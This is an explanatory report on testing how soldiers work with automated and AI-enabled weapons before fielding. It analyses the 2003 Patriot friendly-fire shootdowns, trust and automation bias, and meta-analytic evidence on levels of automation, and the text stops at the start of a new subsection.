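# Testing how soldiers work with automation before military AI systems are fielded

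## Soldiers, automation and the path from prototype to fielded system

Human-factors research studies how people work with equipment. The branch that deals with military automation covers machines that sense, advise or act for soldiers, from software that flags objects in drone video to weapons that can choose and attack targets without further orders. Researchers try to predict whether an operator will follow the machine's advice, lose track of what it is doing, or fail to step in when it goes wrong, and they check these predictions with real users before the machine goes to units.

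In an invented example, the crew of an air-defense vehicle is guarding a bridge when the radar picks up a small aircraft flying low down a valley. The software labels it a hostile drone and recommends firing a missile. The gunner has about eight seconds to accept the recommendation or override it. The software's labels have been right all week, but a friendly helicopter came down the same valley an hour ago, and the vehicle commander is busy on the radio. Engineers have tested the software on thousands of radar tracks, and the gunner has passed every gunnery course, but neither fact shows what the gunner will do in this situation.

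### Automated, AI-enabled, semi-autonomous, autonomous

An automated system follows fixed rules to do a task that a person would otherwise do. For example, a tank's fire-control computer calculates how far ahead of a moving target the gun must point. An AI-enabled system depends wholly or partly on AI to do its job, whether or not it acts on its own. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) gives the military example of software that searches large amounts of sensor data for patterns and possible threats.

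The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) classes software that follows human-written rules as "just software", to which standard test methods apply. The new difficulties for testers come from machine learning, in which a program derives its own procedure from many examples. The guidebook also distinguishes AI from autonomy, which means handing a task to a machine, and AI is one way to do that. For example, software that sifts video uses AI but does not carry out attacks, while a gun that fires at anything approaching above a set speed does not need AI.

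A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole type of tank. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) puts "fire and forget" homing missiles in this class. The missile has no record of which targets the gunner intended, so its classification depends partly on the crew's tactics. The crew has to fire it so that, as far as possible, only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on.

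An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. One example is a ship's close-in gun set to fire automatically at incoming missiles. Weapons that a person supervises and can stop also count as autonomous.

The gunner at the bridge could be operating a semi-autonomous weapon, which fires only with the gunner's consent, or a supervised autonomous weapon, which fires unless the gunner intervenes. The screen might look much the same in both vehicles, but if the gunner is distracted, the semi-autonomous weapon won't fire and the supervised one will. People still disagree about where to draw the line between such categories. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and calls for an update to the Pentagon's definitions.

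### Testing the machine, and testing it with its operator

A machine that passes its own tests and an operator who is competent alone can still fail when they work together. Suppose the software mislabels 50 of every 1,000 tracks, and a gunner who checks a label catches nine mistakes in ten. If the gunner checks every label, 5 mistakes get through. But suppose the gunner starts checking only one label in five because the labels have been correct for a week. The gunner then checks 10 of the 50 bad labels and catches 9, so 41 get through.

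The software's score and the gunner's skill at checking have not changed, but the pair lets through eight times as many errors. This calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the software's mistakes are no harder than average for a person to spot. If radar clutter fools the software, a gunner looking at the same radar picture may well get the same track wrong.

The Department of Defense lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of weapon failure, along with coding errors, jamming and decoys. Practice has been slower to address this risk, even after US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers have concentrated on the performance and reliability of the technology and neglected how it works with its operators.

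The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, covers tests of the AI model alone and of the whole system. Testers score the model against data, including an independent set that shares no items with the training data and that the developers never see. They must then evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including the human-machine team. Testers can use a dataset to measure how often the model's labels are wrong, but they need a gunner in the test to see what happens to the wrong labels.

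Machine learning makes the second kind of test more pressing. A pilot can learn an aircraft's limits because its behavior changes smoothly across most speeds and altitudes, and the exceptions, such as flight near the speed of sound, are well known. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a tiny change in the input to many learned models can produce a very different output, and the weak spots can be scattered across normal operating conditions. No theory predicts where they are. Operators therefore have much less information for judging when to be suspicious, so the guidebook advises testers to examine how well operators know the system's limits.

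### What an interaction model does

An interaction model is a stated set of causes and effects that predicts how an operator and an automated system will perform together. A simple one for the gunner might predict that long runs of correct labels raise trust, that high trust and heavy workload each reduce checking, and that less checking lets more mistakes through. Researchers can test each of these links. An interaction model is different from an AI model, which is the learned program inside the machine, and from a mental model, which is the operator's own idea of how the machine works.

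Designers can use an interaction model to decide whether the gunner should have to confirm the type of aircraft before firing, given the seconds this adds. The model can also help set crew size, since it can predict when one person watching two screens will stop checking either. Trainers can use it to decide how many false labels to plant in an exercise, and test planners can use it to decide which conditions to test. If the model predicts that checking falls away after hours of quiet watch, a twenty-minute trial with a fresh crew will miss the failure.

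Some of this now appears in the Department of Defense guidebook, which lists 13 human-system concepts from the Pentagon's chief AI office, each with an action for testers. Programs should submit a plan showing which tasks fall to the person and which to the machine. Testers should measure workload in both normal and abnormal conditions. They should judge training by its effect on representative soldiers, and keep engineers, contractors and hand-picked "golden" crews out of the sample. Excluding these crews matters a good deal for prediction, since they may check labels that an ordinary crew would accept without checking.

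### Trust, reliance and related terms

Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is whether the operator follows, ignores or overrides the system. The two are often correlated, so it is easy to treat one as a measure of the other.

A soldier can rely on software without trusting it. Suppose the gunner at the bridge saw three false alarms in training and thinks little of the software. Two more tracks have now appeared, the commander is still on the radio, and there is no time to look at anything else, so the gunner accepts the recommendation. The gunner would report low trust on a questionnaire that evening, even though the vehicle's log would show complete reliance. A lecture on the software's weaknesses would not help, because the gunner already believes in them. More time or a second person to check the tracks might help.

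Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do under current conditions. The Department of Defense guidebook uses a slightly different test, based on whether the soldier's *reliance* matches the system's performance. That choice is understandable because reliance is easier to observe than trust. But under this test, the overloaded gunner would count as well calibrated on any day when the software happened to be right.

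Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other information. The guidebook's glossary broadens the term to include people who consistently underestimate a system as well as those who overestimate it, so two documents that report "automation bias" may describe opposite behavior.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For the gunner, that means seeing the track, realizing that it follows the helicopter's route, and expecting it to slow down near the landing site. Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity. Low workload does not guarantee good awareness, because a gunner with nothing to do for six hours may have very little idea of what is in the valley.

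### From concept to fielding

A US system usually goes from concept to prototype, then through soldier touchpoints, developmental tests, a limited user test and an operational test before fielding. Programs repeat some steps and overlap others, but each step usually leaves less of the design open to change.

At the **concept** stage, the Army can write a short document of desired capabilities and then use prototypes and tests to refine them into formal requirements. *Army Modernization* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes this process. Almost everything about the crew's role is still undecided at this stage, including whether the machine recommends or fires, how many people sit in the vehicle, and whether the gunner sees the raw radar picture.

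A **prototype** is an early working version of a system. Builders can still move controls and rewrite software, and the Army can still revise its requirements. But a service can also issue a prototype to soldiers as an interim solution under the "rapid prototyping" route, which gives a program up to five years to demonstrate a capability in an operational environment.

A **soldier touchpoint** is an event at which soldiers try a prototype and give feedback while the design can still change. Some last only a few hours or days and lead to quick adjustments, according to The Company Leader's *Soldier Centered Design* (2024). At one touchpoint, combat medics used a medical application in realistic scenarios. *Inside BATDOK-J's Soldier touchpoint*, published by the military's news service, DVIDS, reports that the event exposed weaknesses that might otherwise have stayed hidden until deployment.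 Another DVIDS article, *Soldier Touch Points Play Critical Role in PEO STRI Priorities*, says the aim is a product that soldiers like and that will not slow them down or weigh them down. Touchpoints suit that aim because an afternoon is long enough to discover problems such as gunners being unable to find the override button. An event that short cannot show whether gunners will still be checking labels in the third week.

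**Developmental tests** come next or run at the same time. Contractors and government testers use them to find faults and correct the design before initial production (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2025). Software, displays, alarms and training plans can still be changed at this stage, and so can hardware, at some expense.

The Army's **limited user test** is an operational test in which a small unit typically takes a few prototypes through realistic missions before the Army decides whether to begin low-rate production. Testers can watch the unit work with the system under its own leaders. Their findings can still change the software, procedures, training and production design, although a major hardware change at this point usually causes delay.

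In the **operational test**, government testers judge whether the system is effective and suitable under realistic conditions, before full-rate production. They traditionally use items from the first low-rate production batch, so the factory has already built some of the vehicles, and moving a screen means refitting them. Software, training, tactics and limits on use are easier to change.

**Fielding** means issuing the system to units for real use. Updates and retraining continue afterward, and testing should too. The Department of Defense guidebook advises programs to evaluate both the soldiers and the machine after fielding, because people often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks.

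In this sequence, the most realistic evidence about crews arrives when the design is hardest to change. Gaydon and Barrett (2026), of the Army Test and Evaluation Command, acknowledge in *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* that under the old model the final evaluation came "too late to influence early decisions or design improvements." The command now wants to collect data throughout a program, including from touchpoints and ordinary unit training, and to brief first results within seven days of an operational event. But GAO found in December 2025 that the department-wide rules for the two acquisition routes that take most weapons spending largely left out iterative testing and continuing feedback from users.

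The order of testing and fielding is changing too. Gaydon and Barrett present the SGT STOUT, an air-defense vehicle armed with missiles and a cannon, as a model of the new approach. Developmental testing began in 2020, and four units received early versions in 2022. In 2024, the command's teams joined those units' exercises to watch soldiers operate and maintain the vehicles against representative threats, ahead of a full-rate production decision planned for fiscal year 2026. These observations came about two years after soldiers received the vehicles, so any flaw the teams found in how crews worked with them was already present in four units.

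## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and what testing had missed

By 2003, Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, had been in service for 19 years, and the Army had tested it many times. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing two airmen in a British Tornado and one in a US Navy F/A-18.

Much of the public account of the crews' role comes from John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He knows the system unusually well, but he also has a stake in one explanation, because he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992. His account can be checked against British and American inquiries, which differ from it on several points.

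### What Patriot left to its crew

When Patriot's radar detects an object, the software opens a "track" for it. It classifies the track by features such as speed, height and angle of descent, and by whether the object answers an IFF (identification friend or foe) query. The query is a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. According to MIT Technology Review, the computers' conclusions appeared as icons on a screen in the control station, a van where two soldiers ran the engagement. An icon might stand for an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own signal.

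In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and a soldier must authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets set criteria unless a soldier stops it. A Patriot battery is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon in the first mode and a supervised autonomous weapon in the second.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that early studies found this logic too "brittle" for Patriot, which works in lower, more crowded airspace where tracks are often ambiguous. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. After the war, the Army was confident in the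 result. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002, automatic engagement was the default in the Army's official guidance.

The mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, and operators had few chances to influence an engagement once it began. The crew's remaining job was to watch the icons, notice any that were wrong and overrule the system in time.

### The Tornado

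At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, Tornado ZG710 was descending through about 18,000 feet toward its base in Kuwait while a nearby Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery, and that an IFF query brought no answer. The track met every criterion for such a missile, and the crew fired in self-defense, as the rules of engagement allowed.

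The soldiers had very little information to check that symbol against. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and had no shared picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. It could query only the encrypted Mode 4, and the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet beginning its descent to land could match them.

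Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British board of inquiry put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, gives three minutes, but counts from the first classification of the Tornado to its destruction. The British figure deserves the most weight because the board had the jet's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. If that figure is right, the crew could have waited a little. The board thought the software would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system."

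The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. By the British account, the crew itself launched the missile, so requiring human consent did not protect the Tornado. This fits Kahn and colleagues' finding that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

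### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Units kept the software in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put their launchers on standby so nothing could fire. On April 2, a ballistic missile track appeared. The tactical director, who controlled several batteries from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile killed Lt. Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

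Accounts differ on whether the track came from the jet. According to Central Command's summary, carried in a press report on the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and the battalion's coordination center then designated its path as a missile track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries made the mistake. In 2007 Hawley also described the jet as misclassified, but wrote ten years later that the track was false and caused by radar interference. In that account, the interceptor flew toward a missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker and homed in on the F/A-18. If the track never came from the jet, better rules for telling jets from missiles would not help.

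Blame is also disputed. Central Command found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, while an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair and that the board had judged with hindsight. The standby arrangement gave commanders a manual check in one place but left automatic firing on in another, and a single ambiguous order removed the check. The Army later added a "Weapon Safe" setting, which requires operators to explicitly consent to an engagement.

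### Two of eleven

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. The number of launches may have been higher, since a battery may fire more than one interceptor at a target. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* noted that Central Command had not announced how many Patriot missiles its forces fired. In 2017 Hawley mistakenly called all 11 "ballistic missile engagements," though the crew engaged the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

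The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claims nine intercepts out of nine and lists the friendly-fire shootdowns separately. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, counted eight successes and one probable success. Both list a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US F-16 attacked a Patriot battery. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and the battery had wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile and targeted it. The 18% figure leaves out this error because the battery did not fire.

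The percentage also depends on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Patriot crews had engaged 90 ballistic missiles and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2%. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so two mistakes amounted to one shootdown per 20,500 flights. The Defense Science Board saw the imbalance between friendly aircraft and enemy missiles as central. Patriot's software and procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile engaged. With that many friendly flights, mistaken shootdowns can make up a large share of all firings even if the error rate per flight is very low.

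### The Army Research Laboratory's review

In 2004, Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory how the air defense branch had reached this point. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," and he was already worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and their "absolute trust in automation." (Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, gives the last phrase as "unwarranted trust.")

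Hawley's team spent the summer and fall reading inquiry files, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. The team traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators without finding out whether they could do it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but training and tactics did not reflect this. After 1991, users believed that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Units drilled set routines and put inexperienced soldiers in key positions, and by 2003 crews were accepting the system's labels with little checking.

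This is an interaction model, but the team built it by working backward from two known outcomes, and the general's request already contained part of the answer. The team could not tell from files and interviews how much each link contributed. That would require a comparison with crews who saw similar tracks and did not fire.

Other evidence supports the training link. The British board independently named firing doctrine and training as contributing factors, noting that the crew that shot down the Tornado was "fully trained" but had not practiced spotting false alarms. An Army lessons-learned briefing obtained by Government Executive described skills in tracking aircraft as "atrophied" after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. The Army's own board criticized "rote drills." Hawley's 1992 warning is also some evidence, because it came 11 years before the shootdowns. It began as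 an unpublished paper, which the laboratory issued in expanded form as *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco.

Hawley later drew four lessons from the case. First, a flawed initial concept may be impossible to repair once development is under way. Patriot's developers had wrongly assumed that automation would remove many human errors and reduce the need for training. Second, training has to become harder as automation grows, and it should include practice on ambiguous cases. Third, testing must measure how crews affect the whole system's performance, because questionnaires miss problems that operators don't know they have. Fourth, an organization has learned from experience only if it changes something.

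### What earlier tests had recorded

Tests and exercises had repeatedly revealed technical problems before the shootdowns. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated logic misclassified tracks. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that joint tests in the early 1990s had already found communications problems in telling friend from foe. The Army's lessons-learned briefing acknowledged that past exercises and tests had positively identified too few aircraft. The Defense Science Board had seen Mode 4 IFF perform poorly in many exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

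Hawley reviewed Patriot's human-factors assessments back to the mid-1980s and found that many of the 2003 problems had begun to appear in test results. But none of the documents discussed whether operators could still supervise the system effectively, or whether they had enough expertise to try. Assessors were still checking controls, displays and symbols and collecting users' opinions, much as they had when Patriot was mostly manual.

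Even the problems that testers recorded rarely led to changes. Program staff usually dismissed poor crew performance as an isolated training issue that units could fix later, but Hawley found that most of these fixes never happened. Everyone also assumed that operators would compensate for the software's known classification errors, but no test checked this assumption, even though the system's safety depended on it.

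Evaluators also lacked the authority to get training problems fixed. When an Army test exposed a hardware fault, the program manager had to produce a "get well" plan before release, and the evaluator tracked it. When the fault lay in training, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible, which did not have to acknowledge the problem or plan a remedy.

### The next build and its user test

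The Post-Deployment Build 6 software was meant to correct many of the faults of 2003. Soldiers trained for its limited user test from fall 2005 through summer 2006 while Hawley's team watched. Hawley and Mares (2007) report in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that the unit completed its training events but that individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Standards were too low, feedback was poor, and the unit did not concentrate on fighting the air battle, the main thing the test would examine. The Army still ran the test from August to November 2006.

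According to Hawley, shootdowns of friendly aircraft were "still all-too-frequent" in the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that the build increased some operators' workload and required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

Hawley doesn't say how many simulated shootdowns there were, and any count would be hard to interpret because the crews were poorly prepared, so the errors might have come from the software, the soldiers or both. Testers also rewrote parts of the script to work around what the crews could not do. The Army had only one suitable simulator, so it could not run what DOT&E called a "robust" battalion-level evaluation, with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The test was therefore a weak check of the conditions that had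 mattered most in 2003, but it does show that a unit prepared in the Army's usual way was not ready to operate the new build safely.

Hawley's team then came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, with a promise of later fixes. After the test of the next build, DOT&E found that the system's complexity exceeded operators' capabilities and training. DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, citing a classified report from April 2013, records that training was still inadequate in the test after that.

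Instructors now teach crews to question the system's classifications, and training includes incidents like those of 2003. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### The Navy's Aegis

Aegis, the Navy's shipboard air-defense system, has a similar range of modes to Patriot's, from manual identification to firing without human action. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy differ more in their habits than in their machines. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and advised sending aircraft to look at an unidentified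 contact, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust their system.

That manual might not have saved the Tornado, however, because it also told sailors that they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct IFF reply came.

The Navy had its own disaster in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, which was fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. More than ten years of Navy research followed. According to Hawley and Mares, it found that good decisions depend on awareness built on deep expertise, and that ships must train whole teams to handle ambiguous situations.

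In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18F and narrowly missed a second jet. The Navy's inquiry judged the shootdown "preventable," according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Task & Purpose reported that physiological and psychological factors may have reduced the watch team's understanding of events.

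The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong label, while the Vincennes crew misread correct information. A test that includes only wrong labels would reward crews for general suspicion and miss errors like the Vincennes crew's. Nobody has published comparable counts of the tracks that Army and Navy crews handled correctly, so these cases can't show which service is safer. The Army did borrow one idea from the Navy. Its Build 6 test included a new fire coordination center, similar to the combat information center on an Aegis ship, to bring more people and information into the decision.

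### What realistic crew testing could have caught

The table gives a judgment on whether the Army would have found each failure by testing Patriot differently before 2003. The test would have used ordinary crews, a few missiles and many friendly aircraft, with some batteries cut off from headquarters and some aircraft transponders switched off.

| Failure in 2003 | Would the crew test have caught it? | Other ways to catch it |
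|---|---|---|
| Crew accepted a wrong missile label | Probably, if testers planted wrong labels | Simulator exercises with surprises |
| Classification criteria matched a jet coming in to land | Probably | Running recorded friendly flights through the software, with no crew |
| Director did not realize that "ready" meant "fire" | Perhaps; it could show confusion about modes | Rehearsing the standby procedure before using it |
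| Tornado's transponder failed without a cockpit warning | No, though it could show how crews treat a silent friendly aircraft | An IFF check after takeoff, which the RAF later recommended |
| Battery lacked Mode 1 codes and its communications equipment | No, though it could show how crews cope without them | A readiness check before the battery went into action |
| Return route ignored the batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire | Unlikely | Joint airspace planning |
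| Radar interference created a false track (Hawley's account) | Only if the test reproduced the interference | Trials with radars operating together |

Testers would have had to create these conditions on purpose. At the wartime rate of two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, a test with 500 friendly flights would have had only about a 2% chance of producing even one. Testers can solve this problem by planting faulty labels and silent transponders, but the resulting error rate is weak evidence of how often such mistakes would occur in war.

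The Tornado shootdown is the stronger case for crew testing. The British board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have let the crew recognize a friendly aircraft even without IFF. Testing an isolated battery could have exposed both the missing information and the crew's habit of firing without it. The missing information would not have shown up in a test with every radio link working. But the Army already knew about the misclassifications and the unreliable IFF, so another critical report might have had as little effect as the earlier ones.

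Crew testing before fielding would have done less to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown, because units adopted the standby procedure only after the Tornado was lost, at most 11 days before the F/A-18 was shot down. A few hours on a simulator during those days might have shown what would happen when someone ordered the launchers to ready.

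## Building a model of the operator from existing research

Hawley's team started from the two Patriot shootdowns and worked backward to explain them. Designers whose vehicle exists only as drawings have no accidents to study, so they have to rely on what researchers already know about other operators and other machines. They usually define the limits of the task, break it into parts and collect studies of similar tasks. From each study they record what caused what, how large the effect was, and which conditions changed it. Then they link the causes in a diagram and write predictions that a later test could prove wrong. The finished diagram can hide how strong the evidence for each link is, because an arrow based on twenty experiments looks the same as one based on a guess.

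### Bounding the task and taking it apart

A model of "soldiers working with AI" would cover too much to predict anything, so it needs a narrower boundary, and drawing one involves deciding which causes matter. For the gunner at the bridge, a workable boundary might be one gunner, one screen, low-flying aircraft, and the eight seconds between the software's recommendation and the shot. That leaves out driving and loading, but it also leaves out the commander's radio, which would be a mistake because the radio keeps the commander from helping.

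Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* with the Army's Next Generation Combat Vehicle, a planned family of vehicles. In the version they studied, seven soldiers ride in one vehicle and control it and two robotic ones. The researchers had no such vehicles to watch and no experienced crews to question, so they limited the study to one group of three vehicles doing one job, "movement to contact," in which a unit advances to find an enemy whose position is unclear.

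The researchers read Army manuals, drew on one researcher's experience as a tank platoon leader, and interviewed two officers, one for two hours and the other for one. From these sources they identified 23 tasks and 169 subtasks, which they grouped into four classes (gunnery, mobility, actions on contact and crew management). They also listed 28 "essential interactions," which are exchanges between at least two people or machines that, if missed, would probably cause the task to go wrong. For example, when searching for targets, the crew has to agree who watches which sector, and whoever sees a target has to say where it is.

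The team then built a taxonomy that sorts interactions by the task, the makeup of the team and the form of communication. One entry might be a robot detecting an obstacle and warning its operator with a symbol on a map. Describing interactions this abstractly helps researchers find relevant studies in other fields. Huang and colleagues based their advice on handing a robot from one soldier to another partly on a study of handovers in several safety-critical jobs, which had led to suggestions for hospitals.

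In interviews, the officers said they had generally avoided their vehicles' digital map screens during battlefield operations because the icons were hard to read and slow to update. They used paper maps, GPS and the radio instead. An analysis based on the manuals alone would have gotten this wrong. But both officers spoke as former platoon leaders, so the analysis is less informative about gunners and drivers, and neither had operated the robots.

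### Describing how much the machine does

To borrow results from cockpits and control rooms, modelers need a common way to describe machines that look nothing alike. The standard one comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It divides a task into four stages, any of which a machine can take over:

- **Information acquisition:** the radar software picks out moving objects from the clutter.
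- **Information analysis:** it combines speed, height and route into the label "hostile drone."
- **Decision and action selection:** it recommends firing a missile.
- **Action implementation:** it aims and launches the missile.

The level of automation can vary within each stage. At the decision stage, a low level might give the gunner a list of options. At a higher level, the software picks one option and carries it out unless the gunner vetoes it, and at the highest level it decides alone. A system can also have different levels at different stages. Patriot's two modes, for example, classified tracks the same way but differed at the decision stage.

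Parasuraman and colleagues meant the scheme as a design tool. Designers choose a level of automation for each stage, then ask how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and manual skill. They then consider how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong action would do. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) apply the same reasoning in *Humans and Autonomy*, an overview of Army research. They think filtering information is a good candidate for automation, but that choosing an action with serious consequences usually needs human oversight.

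Later researchers combined stages and levels into a single idea, the degree of automation, which rises when a machine handles more stages or handles any stage more fully. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives the example of an alarm that names the problem, which has a higher degree of automation than a general warning light but a lower one than an alarm that also recommends a response.

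This ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are, and sometimes it can't even rank them. Suppose one system labels every track but suggests no responses, while another leaves the labeling to the gunner and offers a short list of responses. The first does more at an earlier stage and the second does a little at a later one, so there is no way to say which is more automated. If a modeler assigns them the numbers 3 and 4, the difference between those numbers is arbitrary.

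### Collecting studies and extracting effects

From each study, a modeler records what the researchers varied, what changed, in which direction and under which conditions. For example, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while it worked normally. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. The modeler would therefore draw two arrows from automated action, a positive one to routine performance and a negative one to recovery. More human involvement did not always help in this study, since people and machine did worse when they generated options together than when either did it alone.

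The result of a single experiment may depend on its particular task or participants, so modelers look for a meta-analysis, which combines many experiments. The most influential one on this subject, by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), covers 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that results always rose with automation, −1 means that they always fell, and 0 means that there was no consistent relation.

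| What was measured | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer awareness and worse recovery when the machine stopped. The team compared this to felling trees, where taller trees fall farther. Results varied considerably between experiments. Of the nine experiments on recovery, five found that it got worse with more automation, three found essentially no relation, and one found the opposite.

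The trade-off looked much steeper where automation moved from analyzing information to choosing the action. Among the six experiments that covered this change, the correlation with recovery was −0.90. Designers would most like to use this finding, since it suggests leaving the choice of action to the operator, but only two of the six experiments measured recovery. One was the study by Manzey and colleagues, and the other had the same three authors, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) provides some separate support. In that study, a computer found and identified targets while pilots kept control of weapon release. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation, although that is not the same as taking over after a failure.

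These figures would be of limited use to the designers of the gunner's system. A rank correlation has no units, so it suggests that gunners will recover less well with more automation, but not how much time they will lose. The designers need to know whether the loss is half a second or ten seconds, because the gunner has only eight seconds available. Ranking also loses detail. Endsley and Kaber's experiment enters the meta-analysis with a recovery score of almost exactly zero, even though they reported that one kind of automation did hurt recovery.

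Onnasch and colleagues also defined failure narrowly. They measured recovery after a complete breakdown, when participants had to do the whole task by hand. In 2003, Patriot kept working but displayed a wrong symbol. The meta-analysis counted cases of people following wrong advice as evidence of poor situation awareness, so its recovery figure has little bearing on the kind of failure that killed the Tornado's crew.

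Another difficulty is that 14 of the 18 experiments used students. Of the other four, three used experts and one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. The pattern looked similar in all these groups, but four experiments are too few to show that soldiers respond as students do. Pak (2017) notes in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that some researchers had recruited people who matched the intended users, but had not checked within the same study whether trust depended on the kind of technology. The experiments also date from 1990 to the early 2010s, so none tested how people cope with the scattered, unpredictable errors of modern machine learning.

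Publication bias probably distorts the record too. Researchers who find no effect are less likely to publish, so effects tend to look larger in the studies a modeler can find than they really are. Onnasch's team searched conference papers and asked colleagues for unpublished reports, which reduces but can't remove the problem. Their scoring had the opposite bias, because they treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so a real effect in a small experiment could count as zero. Nobody knows whether the two biases cancel out. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the team's selection criteria reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

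### Noting what changes an effect

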